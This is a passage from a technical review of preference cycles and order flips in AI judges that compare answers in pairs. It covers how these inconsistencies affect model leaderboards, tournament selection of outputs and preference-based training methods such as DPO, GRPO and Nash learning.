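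The cycles counted in that paper probably also include pairs for which the model's preference depended on the order in which it saw the replies. The cycle rate averaged 44% when the models judged how engaging the replies were, but each conversation had six replies, and at most 40% of the triples among six items can be cycles.

Research on other kinds of consistency has produced mixed results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested whether a model's probability estimates for related events fit together, and found that more consistent forecasters predicted real outcomes better. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.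 This may be because a model that applies a wrong idea consistently repeats the same mistake more often.

### Errors that matter less to a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that counting contradictions is a poor way to measure a judge's quality because it gives every pair the same weight. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap in strength between the two items. That gap is 0.08 if the better item wins 52% of the time and 2.94 if it wins 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict in the second case is about 37 times as much evidence against the judge.

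They illustrate this with simulated judges that each agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed mostly on far pairs produced much less accurate rankings than those that disagreed mostly on close pairs.

Brocai and Becker then tested six small models: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 3B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Teachers had already compared the texts in pairs, and human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker counted order flips as ties, fitted a ranking to each model's verdicts, and compared it with the human ranking.

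None of the six models produced a strict cycle on either dataset. This did not make their rankings accurate, since their correlations with the human rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Ties still caused 4% to 29% of triples to violate transitivity. The rate of these violations had a correlation of 0.93 with the flip rate, so it too mostly measured flips.

The table shows how each measure of consistency correlated with the accuracy of the ranking, across the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

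| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | p-value, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Same verdict in both orders, far pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Transitivity violations | −0.61 | 0.174 |

The fifth test concerned which position a model favored when it flipped, and that had almost no relation to accuracy.

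The best example is Gemma 3 4B, which gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet its ranking was almost as accurate, with a correlation of 0.68 against nano's 0.69. Its consistent verdicts were concentrated on pairs of texts that were far apart, and these verdicts were enough to recover a similar ranking.

To test far-pair consistency, however, Brocai and Becker used the human scores to decide which pairs were far apart. A developer who already has such scores can measure the judge's accuracy directly. Cycles and flips are more practical tests because detecting them requires no human labels.

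### Whether these results conflict

Feng and colleagues recommend contradictions as a proxy for accuracy, while Brocai and Becker call them too noisy for choosing a judge. But in both studies, less consistent judges tended to be less accurate. Brocai and Becker's correlation of −0.61 had a p-value of about 0.04 before correction for multiple tests. With only 12 data points, its confidence interval runs from about zero to −0.9, which includes correlations as strong as those in the Sage test by Feng and colleagues.

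Combining the two datasets also hides part of the relationship between violations and accuracy. The correlation is −0.54 for the school texts and −0.77 for the essays, though each figure is based on only six models.

The studies also differ in ways that should make the correlation weaker in Brocai and Becker's. They tested only small models, whose rankings were fairly similar in accuracy, and a narrow range of ability makes any link harder to detect. They also measured the accuracy of a whole ranking, which changes little when a judge mixes up close items, whereas Feng and colleagues compared Sage with error rates on labeled answers, where every mistake counts the same.

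A high flip rate is a reason to expect more wrong verdicts, but those mistakes may do little harm if the developer only needs a rough ranking. Either way, flip rates are a risky way to decide which of two judges is more accurate. On the student essays, GPT-5.4 nano was significantly more consistent than GPT-5.4 mini, but their rankings were equally accurate.

Neither study shows whether strict cycles predict errors beyond what flips already predict. Testing this would require judges with similar flip rates but different cycle rates, and labeled answers to measure their accuracy.

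### Coherence within a run and stability across runs

Pokharel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistency in a judge. Coherence is how well the verdicts in one run fit a single ranking, and stability is how similar the rankings from separate runs are. A method that picks a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison from it is perfectly coherent but unstable, while a method that repeats the same cycles in every run is stable but incoherent.

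They measured coherence and stability for the three small open models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients. They measured coherence with ζ, where 1 means no cycles. To measure stability, they ran each model twice on separate random samples of 40% of the pairs, turned each set of verdicts into a ranking and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs the rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders.

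| Cases ranked | Llama 3 8B: ζ / τ | DeepSeek-R1 8B: ζ / τ | Qwen2.5 7B: ζ / τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless young people | 0.92 / 0.923 | 0.85 / 0.887 | 0.84 / 0.925 |
| Homeless families | 0.87 / 0.880 | 0.82 / 0.885 | 0.79 / 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 / 0.895 | 0.84 / 0.896 | 0.82 / 0.897 |

Qwen was the most stable model on all four datasets, including one of single adults, even though Llama had fewer cycles on each. The researchers conclude that a developer who checks only one measure could choose the wrong model.

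The difference in stability is substantial only for some groups. Among families, Qwen's two rankings disagreed on 3.5% of pairs and Llama's on 6%. Among young people and emergency patients, the two models' τ values differed by about 0.002 or less, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance with only a single pair of runs.

Stability also depends on how many comparisons the developer collects. In simulations with a Bradley–Terry judge, Pokharel and colleagues held ζ at 0.5 and compared rankings from two independent runs. Agreement rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item was compared more times. For any given number of items, rankings were more accurate when ζ was higher. That result depends on the simulation's assumption that the judge makes random errors but has no bias.

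The researchers acknowledge that, with real cases, neither measure can detect a consistent bias. A judge that always put younger patients first would have a ζ of 1 and produce nearly the same ranking in every run, no matter how sick the older patients were.

The paper recommends that developers first have the judge compare every pair in a small sample and calculate ζ. If ζ is high but the rankings differ between runs, they should collect more comparisons. If ζ is low, the paper warns that more data won't fix the inconsistency. That is true of ζ, but more comparisons can still improve the ranking. When the judge's errors are random, they average out, so even a judge with many cycles can produce an accurate order. More comparisons don't help if the judge makes the same mistakes every time.

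## What cycles do to rankings and automated selection

Cycles have little effect on a ranking of models averaged over hundreds of prompts, but they can determine which output a judge selects from several similar ones. A leaderboard's order can also change with the model used as the baseline, even when the judge's overall verdicts contain no cycle.

### Leaderboards with one baseline

Ranking models by how often they beat one baseline, as AlpacaEval does, takes only 19 sets of comparisons for 20 models, but the ranking can depend on which model is the baseline.

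Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. If A is the baseline, C wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%. A's win rate against itself counts as 50%, so the order is C, A, B. With B as the baseline the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A, so each baseline puts a different model first.

Changing the baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle. All baselines agree only if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under that rule, a model that usually beats another also does at least as well against any third model, so no baseline can reverse the two.

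Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on their 20 models, whose overall win rates contained no strict cycles. They made 20 rankings, using each model once as the baseline. Only four models (20%) had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings.

In the example described earlier, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. GPT-4-Turbo was therefore predicted to match GPT-4o's 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The two models tie if either one is the baseline, while GPT-4-Turbo leads by four points if Claude is. If GPT-4-Turbo's exact win rate against GPT-4o were 49.9%, which also rounds to 50%, changing the baseline would reverse their order.

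The rankings may be more stable than these figures make them look. When one model climbs from tenth place to fifth, it pushes five others down, so six models change rank. Some changes could also be noise, because a win rate from 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Models with similar win rates could swap places on a different set of instructions, even with the same baseline. Xu and colleagues don't report how many changes such noise would cause.

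*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares single-baseline rankings with a ranking based on all pairs and concludes that the choice of baseline affects reliability about as much as the choice of judge. It recommends a mediocre model as the baseline instead of a leading one, because that gives more statistical power.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why two models are harder to tell apart when the baseline is much stronger than both. If their strengths differ by 0.4 in log-odds, they win 50% and 60% of comparisons against a baseline as strong as the weaker one. Against a baseline 3 stronger than the weaker one, they win 4.7% and 6.9%. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, while the sampling error only halves.

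### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results. They use the judge's probabilities as fractional wins, so a 70% preference counts as 0.7 of a win for one model and 0.3 for the other.

A round-robin doesn't remove cycles. If every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins. A model's losses in a cycle still count against it, but no single opponent determines its rank.

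The researchers compared both methods with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. They also tried each method with length control, which statistically corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Spearman and Kendall correlations measure how well two rankings agree, and Kendall's can be converted into the number of pairs the rankings place in opposite orders.

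| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs of models ordered differently from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| One baseline, length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| Round-robin, length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

With length control, the round-robin corrected a net four of the 190 pairs of models. Adding length control to the single-baseline ranking corrected 18 pairs. For this judge, a consistent bias toward long answers caused far more ranking errors than the choice of baseline, and counting cycles would not have revealed that bias.

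The round-robin also uses ten times as many comparisons, which would make a ranking more accurate even if the judge were perfectly transitive, so it is unclear whether its advantage comes from handling intransitivity.

That cost is the main objection to the method. For 20 models and 805 instructions, it requires about 153,000 comparisons, before any repetition or swapping of orders. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper version called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

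1. The new model plays a random opponent from the ranking, on all instructions.
2. The Bradley–Terry model gives it a provisional strength.
3. It plays the opponent closest to it in strength that it has not yet met, and the strengths are updated.
4. Step 3 repeats until the new model has played about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

With SWIM, adding a twentieth model means comparing it with five opponents instead of 19, and ranking all 20 models takes 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a full round-robin. SWIM concentrates on close pairs, where judges are least consistent, but without length control its ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round-robin's did.

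### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Any method that compares only some pairs has to choose which ones, and that choice can affect the result. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved this for Elo, which in effect fits the Bradley–Terry model one match at a time. Whenever the true win rates don't fit that model exactly, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings.

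Their proof uses schedules with only one chain of matches between any two players. In the three-model cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, which is worth about 70 Elo points. If the only matches are A against B and B against C, A ends up 141 points above C, even though C would beat A 60% of the time. If the matches are instead B against C and C against A, B finishes first and A last. A leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline is a schedule of this kind.

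A full round-robin avoids this problem by giving every pair equal weight, but its results still depend on which models take part. In the same example, all three models tie. If the developer of C enters two more versions that perform identically, B moves into first because it does well against all three versions of C, and A drops to last, even though A beats B.

### Removing the cycles

Another approach is to repair the verdicts before ranking the items. An algorithm finds a minimum feedback arc set, which is the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal leaves no cycles, then reverses those verdicts and ranks the items by the result.

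*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested whether this brings rankings closer to human ones. Four judges compared the coherence of summaries from eight systems, and the reference order came from human scores. The paper reports Kendall correlations, which correspond to the following numbers of misplaced pairs.

| Judge | Misplaced pairs, ranking by wins | Misplaced pairs, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
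| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

Removing cycles corrected one pair for Llama, made one pair wrong for GPT-4o-mini and changed nothing for the other two models. The Schulze method, an election rule designed to handle cycles, produced the same scores as removing them. Ranking by wins and fitting the Bradley–Terry model also produced the same scores as each other, as expected when every pair is compared equally often.

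According to the paper, the verdicts had almost no cycles to begin with, so the algorithm had few verdicts to reverse. The paper recommends using cycles to find documents that a person should check, rather than to repair the ranking.

Mistral's result points to a second limit. The repair didn't help Mistral, even though it had the most cycles of the four judges and by far the worst ranking, with nearly half the pairs misplaced. The algorithm looks for the order closest to the judge's verdicts, so if most of those verdicts fit a wrong order, it will keep that order.

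### Many prompts or one

Random cycles matter little on a leaderboard because they rarely run in the same direction on every prompt. Suppose three models have a clear order of quality, and on each prompt the judge has a 60% chance of preferring the better model in each pair, independently of the other pairs. The judge will produce a cycle on 24% of prompts. But over 805 prompts, the chance that a weaker model wins more comparisons than a stronger one is less than one in a million.

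This is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose judge gave inconsistent judgments on individual instructions but consistent averaged win rates. They found only one overall cycle, using a single call per comparison in random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. Averaging offers less protection when models are nearly equal, because a small error can then change which one has the majority.

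Averaging also can't remove a cycle that reflects real differences between the models. If coding, writing and search prompts are equally common and each kind favors a different order of the models, the overall win rates can form a cycle, as votes do in Condorcet's paradox, even if the judge is consistent on every prompt. Separate rankings for each kind of task would describe these models better than a single ranking.

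When a judge chooses among several answers to one prompt, there are no other prompts to average over. The answers also often come from the same model, which makes close pairs and therefore contradictions more likely. If the answers are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the judge chooses. But answers that look similar to the judge may differ in a way that matters. For example, only one of two similar programs may work.

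### How the draw decides a knockout

Developers often use knockout tournaments to choose one output because they need few comparisons. A knockout among eight outputs takes seven, while a round-robin takes 28. But if the judge's verdicts form a cycle, the draw determines the winner. In the earlier example with three outputs, the one that sits out the first match always wins.

Adding a fourth output, D, that loses to all the others fills the bracket but doesn't solve the problem, because whichever output draws D in the first round wins the final.

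The developer would not notice any of this, because a knockout among three outputs uses two verdicts and the cycle becomes visible only with the third. A round-robin would show that each output had won once, and the developer could then treat them as tied, ask the judge again or have a person decide.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament to choose among a model's solutions to the same problem. In each match, several AI judges compare two solutions, each on a different aspect, and the majority decides. The paper acknowledges that a strong solution could lose early to a difficult opponent but reports that this is rarely a concern in practice. Majority votes over aspects can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent, as in Condorcet's paradox. This may be harmless on a mathematics problem, because if all the solutions in the cycle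 are correct, whichever of them wins will be correct.

Larger pools need more rounds, so a strong candidate is more likely to be eliminated by chance. *From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that chooses conditions for chemical reactions, such as the solvent and catalyst. A panel of AI agents narrows 5,000 candidates to 50 in a knockout tournament that pairs candidates at random in each round. A candidate must win six or seven matches in a row to survive, so one with a 90% chance of winning each match has only about an even chance of reaching the final 50. Losing any single candidate matters less, though, because the system keeps 50.

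### Choosing research ideas

The best-known system of this type is Google's Co-Scientist, which generates research hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a version in which Gemini 2.0 models both write the hypotheses and judge them in an Elo tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The judge compares top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. Other agents then refine and combine the top-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament, so the ratings determine which ideas the system develops further.

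The developers tested the judge by running 2,000 matches in both orders. With a simple comparison prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the hypothesis shown second. With the debate prompt, the differences between the two orders were spread evenly around zero, so the judge had almost no overall bias toward either position. Individual verdicts could still flip when the order changed, as long as they flipped equally often in each direction.

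Gottweis and colleagues also checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher Elo ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. The ratings therefore contain information about quality, at least for questions with a known answer.

There is less evidence for open research questions. On 11 research goals, experts ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but each system would average 2.5 if the experts had no preference. The test also compared Co-Scientist only with other systems, so it doesn't show whether the tournament puts Co-Scientist's own ideas in the right order.

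Gottweis and colleagues do not appear to have published a cycle rate, and the tournament's design makes it hard to measure. The system gives priority to matching hypotheses that are similar, new or highly rated, so many triples will lack at least one verdict. Hamilton and colleagues' theorem also applies to this selective matching. If the judge's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a hypothesis's rating depends partly on which opponents it met. Gottweis and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and colleagues on this limitation but consider Elo a good proxy for relative rank.

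Human review reduces the risk. In a test on drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory experiments. Three of the five drugs inhibited the growth of cancer cells. A cycle among the first few candidates would only have changed their order on the list, but a cycle near the cutoff could have kept a good candidate off it.

### Choosing agent runs

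When an AI agent attempts the same task several times, a judge can pick which attempt to submit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among attempts on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line.

The judge reads two runs together and scores each from 1 to 20. The researchers average all 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than taking the most likely one. They then convert the difference between the two runs' averages into fractional wins. Cycles remain possible because the judge sees both runs at once, so a run's score can change with its opponent. If each run got the same score against every opponent, the ranking would be transitive.

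The choice between similar runs can matter. In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Two runs produced faster queries, but only one had properly checked its result against the original, and the other failed the benchmark's hidden test. When the judge scored the runs from 1 to 5, it rated them equal in 88 of 100 trials. With the averaged 20-point scores, it preferred the correct run in 77 trials and the faulty one in 23.

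Kwok and colleagues also measured how much the tournament format matters, using 20 runs per task. In the full round-robin, the judge compares every pair. In a version with fewer comparisons, the judge first compares each run with two others, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other so that position bias tends to cancel. The judge then compares every run with only the leaders of that first round, called pivots.

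| Method | Comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Full round-robin | 13,111 | 67.4% |

A single pivot achieves nearly 90% of the round-robin's improvement with a fifth of the comparisons. If cycles often changed the selected run from a successful one to a failed one, relying on one opponent should have reduced the improvement by more than 1.6 percentage points. The small loss suggests that the judge's contradictions were either rare or mostly among runs with the same outcome.

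The judge still misses many successful runs. In a separate test where GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times, an average run solved 83.1% of tasks, the selected run solved 86.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. A cycle could cause such a miss, but so could a consistent preference for the wrong run, which no tournament format would correct. The verdicts from a full round-robin are enough to count how often each happens, but Kwok and colleagues do not appear to have published those counts.

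## What cycles do to training on AI feedback

When a developer trains a model on AI feedback, a cycle in the judge's verdicts mostly weakens the training signal. The usual methods give each answer one score, and answers in an evenly balanced cycle all get the same score. Repeated training on cyclic preferences can also make the model cycle without settling, but the evidence for this comes from proofs and small simulations, not from language models. The most direct experiment found a small benefit from removing cycles before training, and part of that benefit may be due to chance.

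### From verdicts to a training signal

The oldest way to train on pairwise verdicts is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, set out the standard procedure. For each verdict, training reduces the loss

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward r as the strength. The loss is 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers with a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, such as the one it started from.

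Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model, but as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) explains, it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO divides the trained model's probability of writing an answer by the reference model's, and the answer's score is the logarithm of that ratio times a constant. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

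Other methods make the comparisons during reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

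### Why one score per answer cannot represent a cycle

Take the earlier judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of trials. The three gaps in score, s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A, always add up to zero. For a gap d, the average log-likelihood of a verdict is

f(d) = 0.7 ln σ(d) + 0.3 ln σ(−d)

This curve bends downward everywhere, so the total for three gaps that average zero is highest when all three are zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training with a reward model then favors none of the three answers, and DPO keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

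When the judge compares answers during reinforcement learning, the signal disappears only on average. With one verdict per pair, this judge produces a cycle 37% of the time, as noted earlier. Each answer then has one win, and GRPO makes no change. The other 63% of the time, the verdicts form a ranking, and GRPO gives the three answers values of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Each answer is equally likely to come first, so these updates cancel over many repetitions. But each update is as large as one from a judge with a clear preference, so the cycle adds noise to training.

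A cycle removes the signal only among the answers in it. If a fourth answer, D, loses to the other three, it still gets a lower score, and training still makes it less likely.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated three equal groups of people whose rankings of red, green and blue formed a Condorcet cycle, and drew 2,048 comparisons from them. When they used these comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, it ended up always answering green.

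Sampling error can explain such a result. With 2,048 comparisons, chance would typically leave the Bradley–Terry scores of two colors about 0.06 apart. When training penalizes diverging from the reference model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds between two answers by exp(score gap / penalty weight). A gap of 0.06 multiplies the odds by about 1.8 if the penalty weight is 0.1, and by about 400 if it is 0.01.

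Giving each answer one score can also produce a surprising result without a cycle. In another of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' simulations, 40% of people ranked the colors red, green, blue, and the other 60% ranked them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colors with 60% of the votes, but red has a higher average win rate (70% against 60%) because everyone prefers red to green. The trained model answered red. When the researchers removed green from the choices, it answered blue. The majority preferences can still be ranked, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity because red beats green by more than blue does.

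### The money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the best-known argument against cyclic preferences in 1955. In their example, Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank.

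Suppose he starts as an assistant professor. The department head offers to make him an associate professor for a small payment, and he accepts. He then pays to become a full professor, and again to go back to being an assistant professor. He has paid three times and has the job he started with, although he preferred the new job at every step.

Something similar could happen in an automated improvement loop that keeps one answer, or one version of a model, and replaces it whenever the judge prefers a new one. With the 70% cycle, the loop can move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Each step has a 70% win rate, which corresponds to an apparent gain of 147 Elo points. A developer who added up the three steps would record a gain of about 440 points, even though the loop had returned to A.

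If the loop returns to exactly the same A, it has wasted only computing time. But each new answer could also be slightly worse in a way too minor to change the judge's choice, such as being a little longer. The loop would then return to a worse version of A and could start again. This gradual loss of quality is the closest equivalent of Mr. S.'s payments.

The argument applies only if the same options come up again, which can happen when a loop chooses among a fixed set of prompts or answers. A model that writes new text rarely produces the same long answer twice, though it could return to an earlier style.

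The loop also depends on the developer comparing each version only with the one before it. If the developer compared each version with the original A, the win rate would be 70% for C, 30% for B and 50% for the final A, and the drop to 30% would reveal the problem at the second step.

Most importantly, the cycle must be stable. Suppose a loop repeatedly compares its current answer with one of the other two, chosen at random, and keeps the winner. The judge from the Bradley–Terry example prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 78%. With this judge, the loop sometimes replaces a better answer with a worse one, but in the long run it holds A 58% of the time, B 25% and C 17%. With the 70% cycle, it holds each answer a third of the time. Stable cycles seem to be much less common than order flips and random errors, so most loops should resemble the Bradley–Terry case.

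Philosophers have also disputed the original argument. Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse the next one. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a version that works even on someone who plans ahead, provided the other party keeps renewing the offer. Either way, a training loop that processes only the current pair lacks the foresight that Schick's defense requires. The loop also produces its own offers, so it doesn't need an outside exploiter as the case of Mr. S. does.

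### When repeated training goes in circles

A model in training usually shifts probability among many answers instead of swapping one for another. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically, using Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, a new policy starts from the reference model and gives more probability to answers with high win rates.

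Three settings determine what happens. The first, α, is how closely the reference follows the current model, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). λ is the share of comparison answers that come from the current model, and β is the strength of the update. If each answer in a three-answer cycle beats the next with probability 0.5 + a, an even mixture is a resting point. But a policy that starts near the even mixture circles around it without settling if

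α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

They also proved a condition under which training always settles. For the 70% cycle, where a = 0.2, the two results give these limits.

| α | Always settles if βλ is below | Circles if βλ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

The strength β is one divided by the penalty weight. If all comparison answers come from the current model, a penalty weight of 0.1 makes βλ equal to 10, which is enough to cause circling in every row. Weaker cycles are less dangerous, and for a 55% cycle with a fixed reference, the upper limit rises from 8.7 to about 35. The fixed reference serves as a memory, which the agent in a money pump lacks.

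Chen and colleagues then simulated the process with human ratings of four answers per prompt. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which produced cycles for 118 prompts. Over 3,000 rounds, the oscillations generally became stronger as α or βλ increased. But the simulation tracked four probabilities rather than a language model, and the cycles arose partly because the quality changed from pair to pair.

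Repeated training on consistent preferences causes a different problem. If the judge's preferences satisfy strong transitivity and the reference policy follows the model completely, the model eventually puts all its probability on the top answer. Removing every cycle would therefore not make repeated training safe, especially if the judge's top answer is wrong.

### Preference learning without a ranking

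The usual preference models assume that preferences are transitive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage, since real preferences may contain cycles. The main alternative treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and the policy whose answer the judge prefers wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

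In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the probability each. Against A, this mixture wins 50% of the time with A, 30% with B and 70% with C, for an average of 50%. The same holds against B and C. Any other mixture loses more than half the time to at least one of the three answers. For example, C wins 55% of the time against a policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

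Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that it matches the equilibrium of Nash learning if people who are indifferent choose at random. If one answer beats all the others, it gets all the probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the solution is usually unique, though exact ties can allow several. In the color experiment, a training method that aims at this equilibrium chose red, green and blue about a third of the time each. It also chose blue in the example where the reward model led to red.

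The two approaches can disagree sharply when a cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%.

| Answer | Average win rate | Share in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 29% |
| B | 40% | 14% |
| C | 45% | 57% |

A reward model ranks A first, while the lottery gives C the most probability because C beats A. Whether the reward model or the lottery is better depends on why the cycle exists. If the verdicts reflect real preferences, a policy that always answers A will lose to C 60% of the time. But if the right order is A, B, C and the judge is wrong about A and C, the lottery gives the worst answer more than half the probability. The case for Nash learning is therefore weaker for an AI judge that makes mistakes than for a group of people who disagree.

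Nash learning still needs the judge's preference for each pair, and a general preference model can supply it without assuming a ranking. It describes each answer with several numbers instead of one. For example, it could represent a cycle among A, B and C with just two coordinates per answer, by placing the answers at equal distances around a circle and having each one beat the next one clockwise.

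Two numbers are not enough if a fourth answer, D, beats all three. On the circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and no half of the circle contains all of A, B and C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested preference models on data with this structure. A two-dimensional general model failed to learn the cycle. The paper's own model, which treats the transitive and cyclic parts separately, learned both. The researchers built the cycles by choosing a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, for each pair. So the test shows that a model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contains enough of them to matter.

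*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also applies the approach to language models that improve by training on their own answers, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which generate images.

### Training on raw and cleaned verdicts

The experiments described so far used artificial cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the cycles in an AI judge's own verdicts harm training. The researchers first measured how often a judge's verdicts on four answers to the same question contained a strict cycle. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with the 62.5% expected from coin flips.

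They then trained two models on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3 32B as the judge. One version of the reward was each answer's win rate. For the other, an algorithm ranked the answers to fit most of the verdicts, deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, and rewarded each answer with its remaining wins minus losses. The table gives the average of five training runs.

| Trained model and benchmark | Before training | Win rates | Cycles removed |
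|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, Arena-Hard | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, MT-Bench first turn | 7.31 | 7.58 | 8.06 |
| Qwen3 14B, WritingBench | 7.95 | 8.44 | 8.56 |
| Qwen3 8B, Arena-Hard | 49.2 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, MT-Bench first turn | 6.58 | 6.89 | 7.46 |
| Qwen3 8B, WritingBench | 7.65 | 8.39 | 8.37 |

On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.3 and 0.6 points. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so neither gain is clearly larger than chance. In a retest of the 14B model with the same judge prompt, both methods scored about a point lower, but the gap between them was similar. With each of three other prompts, cleaning scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher. The gains on MT-Bench are larger relative to the variation between runs. AI judges graded all these benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

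One of the paper's controls makes the Arena-Hard result harder to interpret. The 14B model trained with HodgeRank, a method that fits scores by least squares, reached 52.5. When every pair has a verdict, HodgeRank's scores differ from win rates only in scale, and GRPO removes that difference. Unless the handling of ties made the difference, the two methods should have trained equally good models, but the models' Arena-Hard scores differed by 0.9 points.

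Cleaning can help when the other verdicts make it clear which one is wrong. In the earlier example with five answers, counting raw wins ties A with B and C with D. Deleting the mistaken verdict "D beats A" breaks both ties in the right order. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and purely random errors, about 85% of the verdicts the algorithm deleted were wrong.

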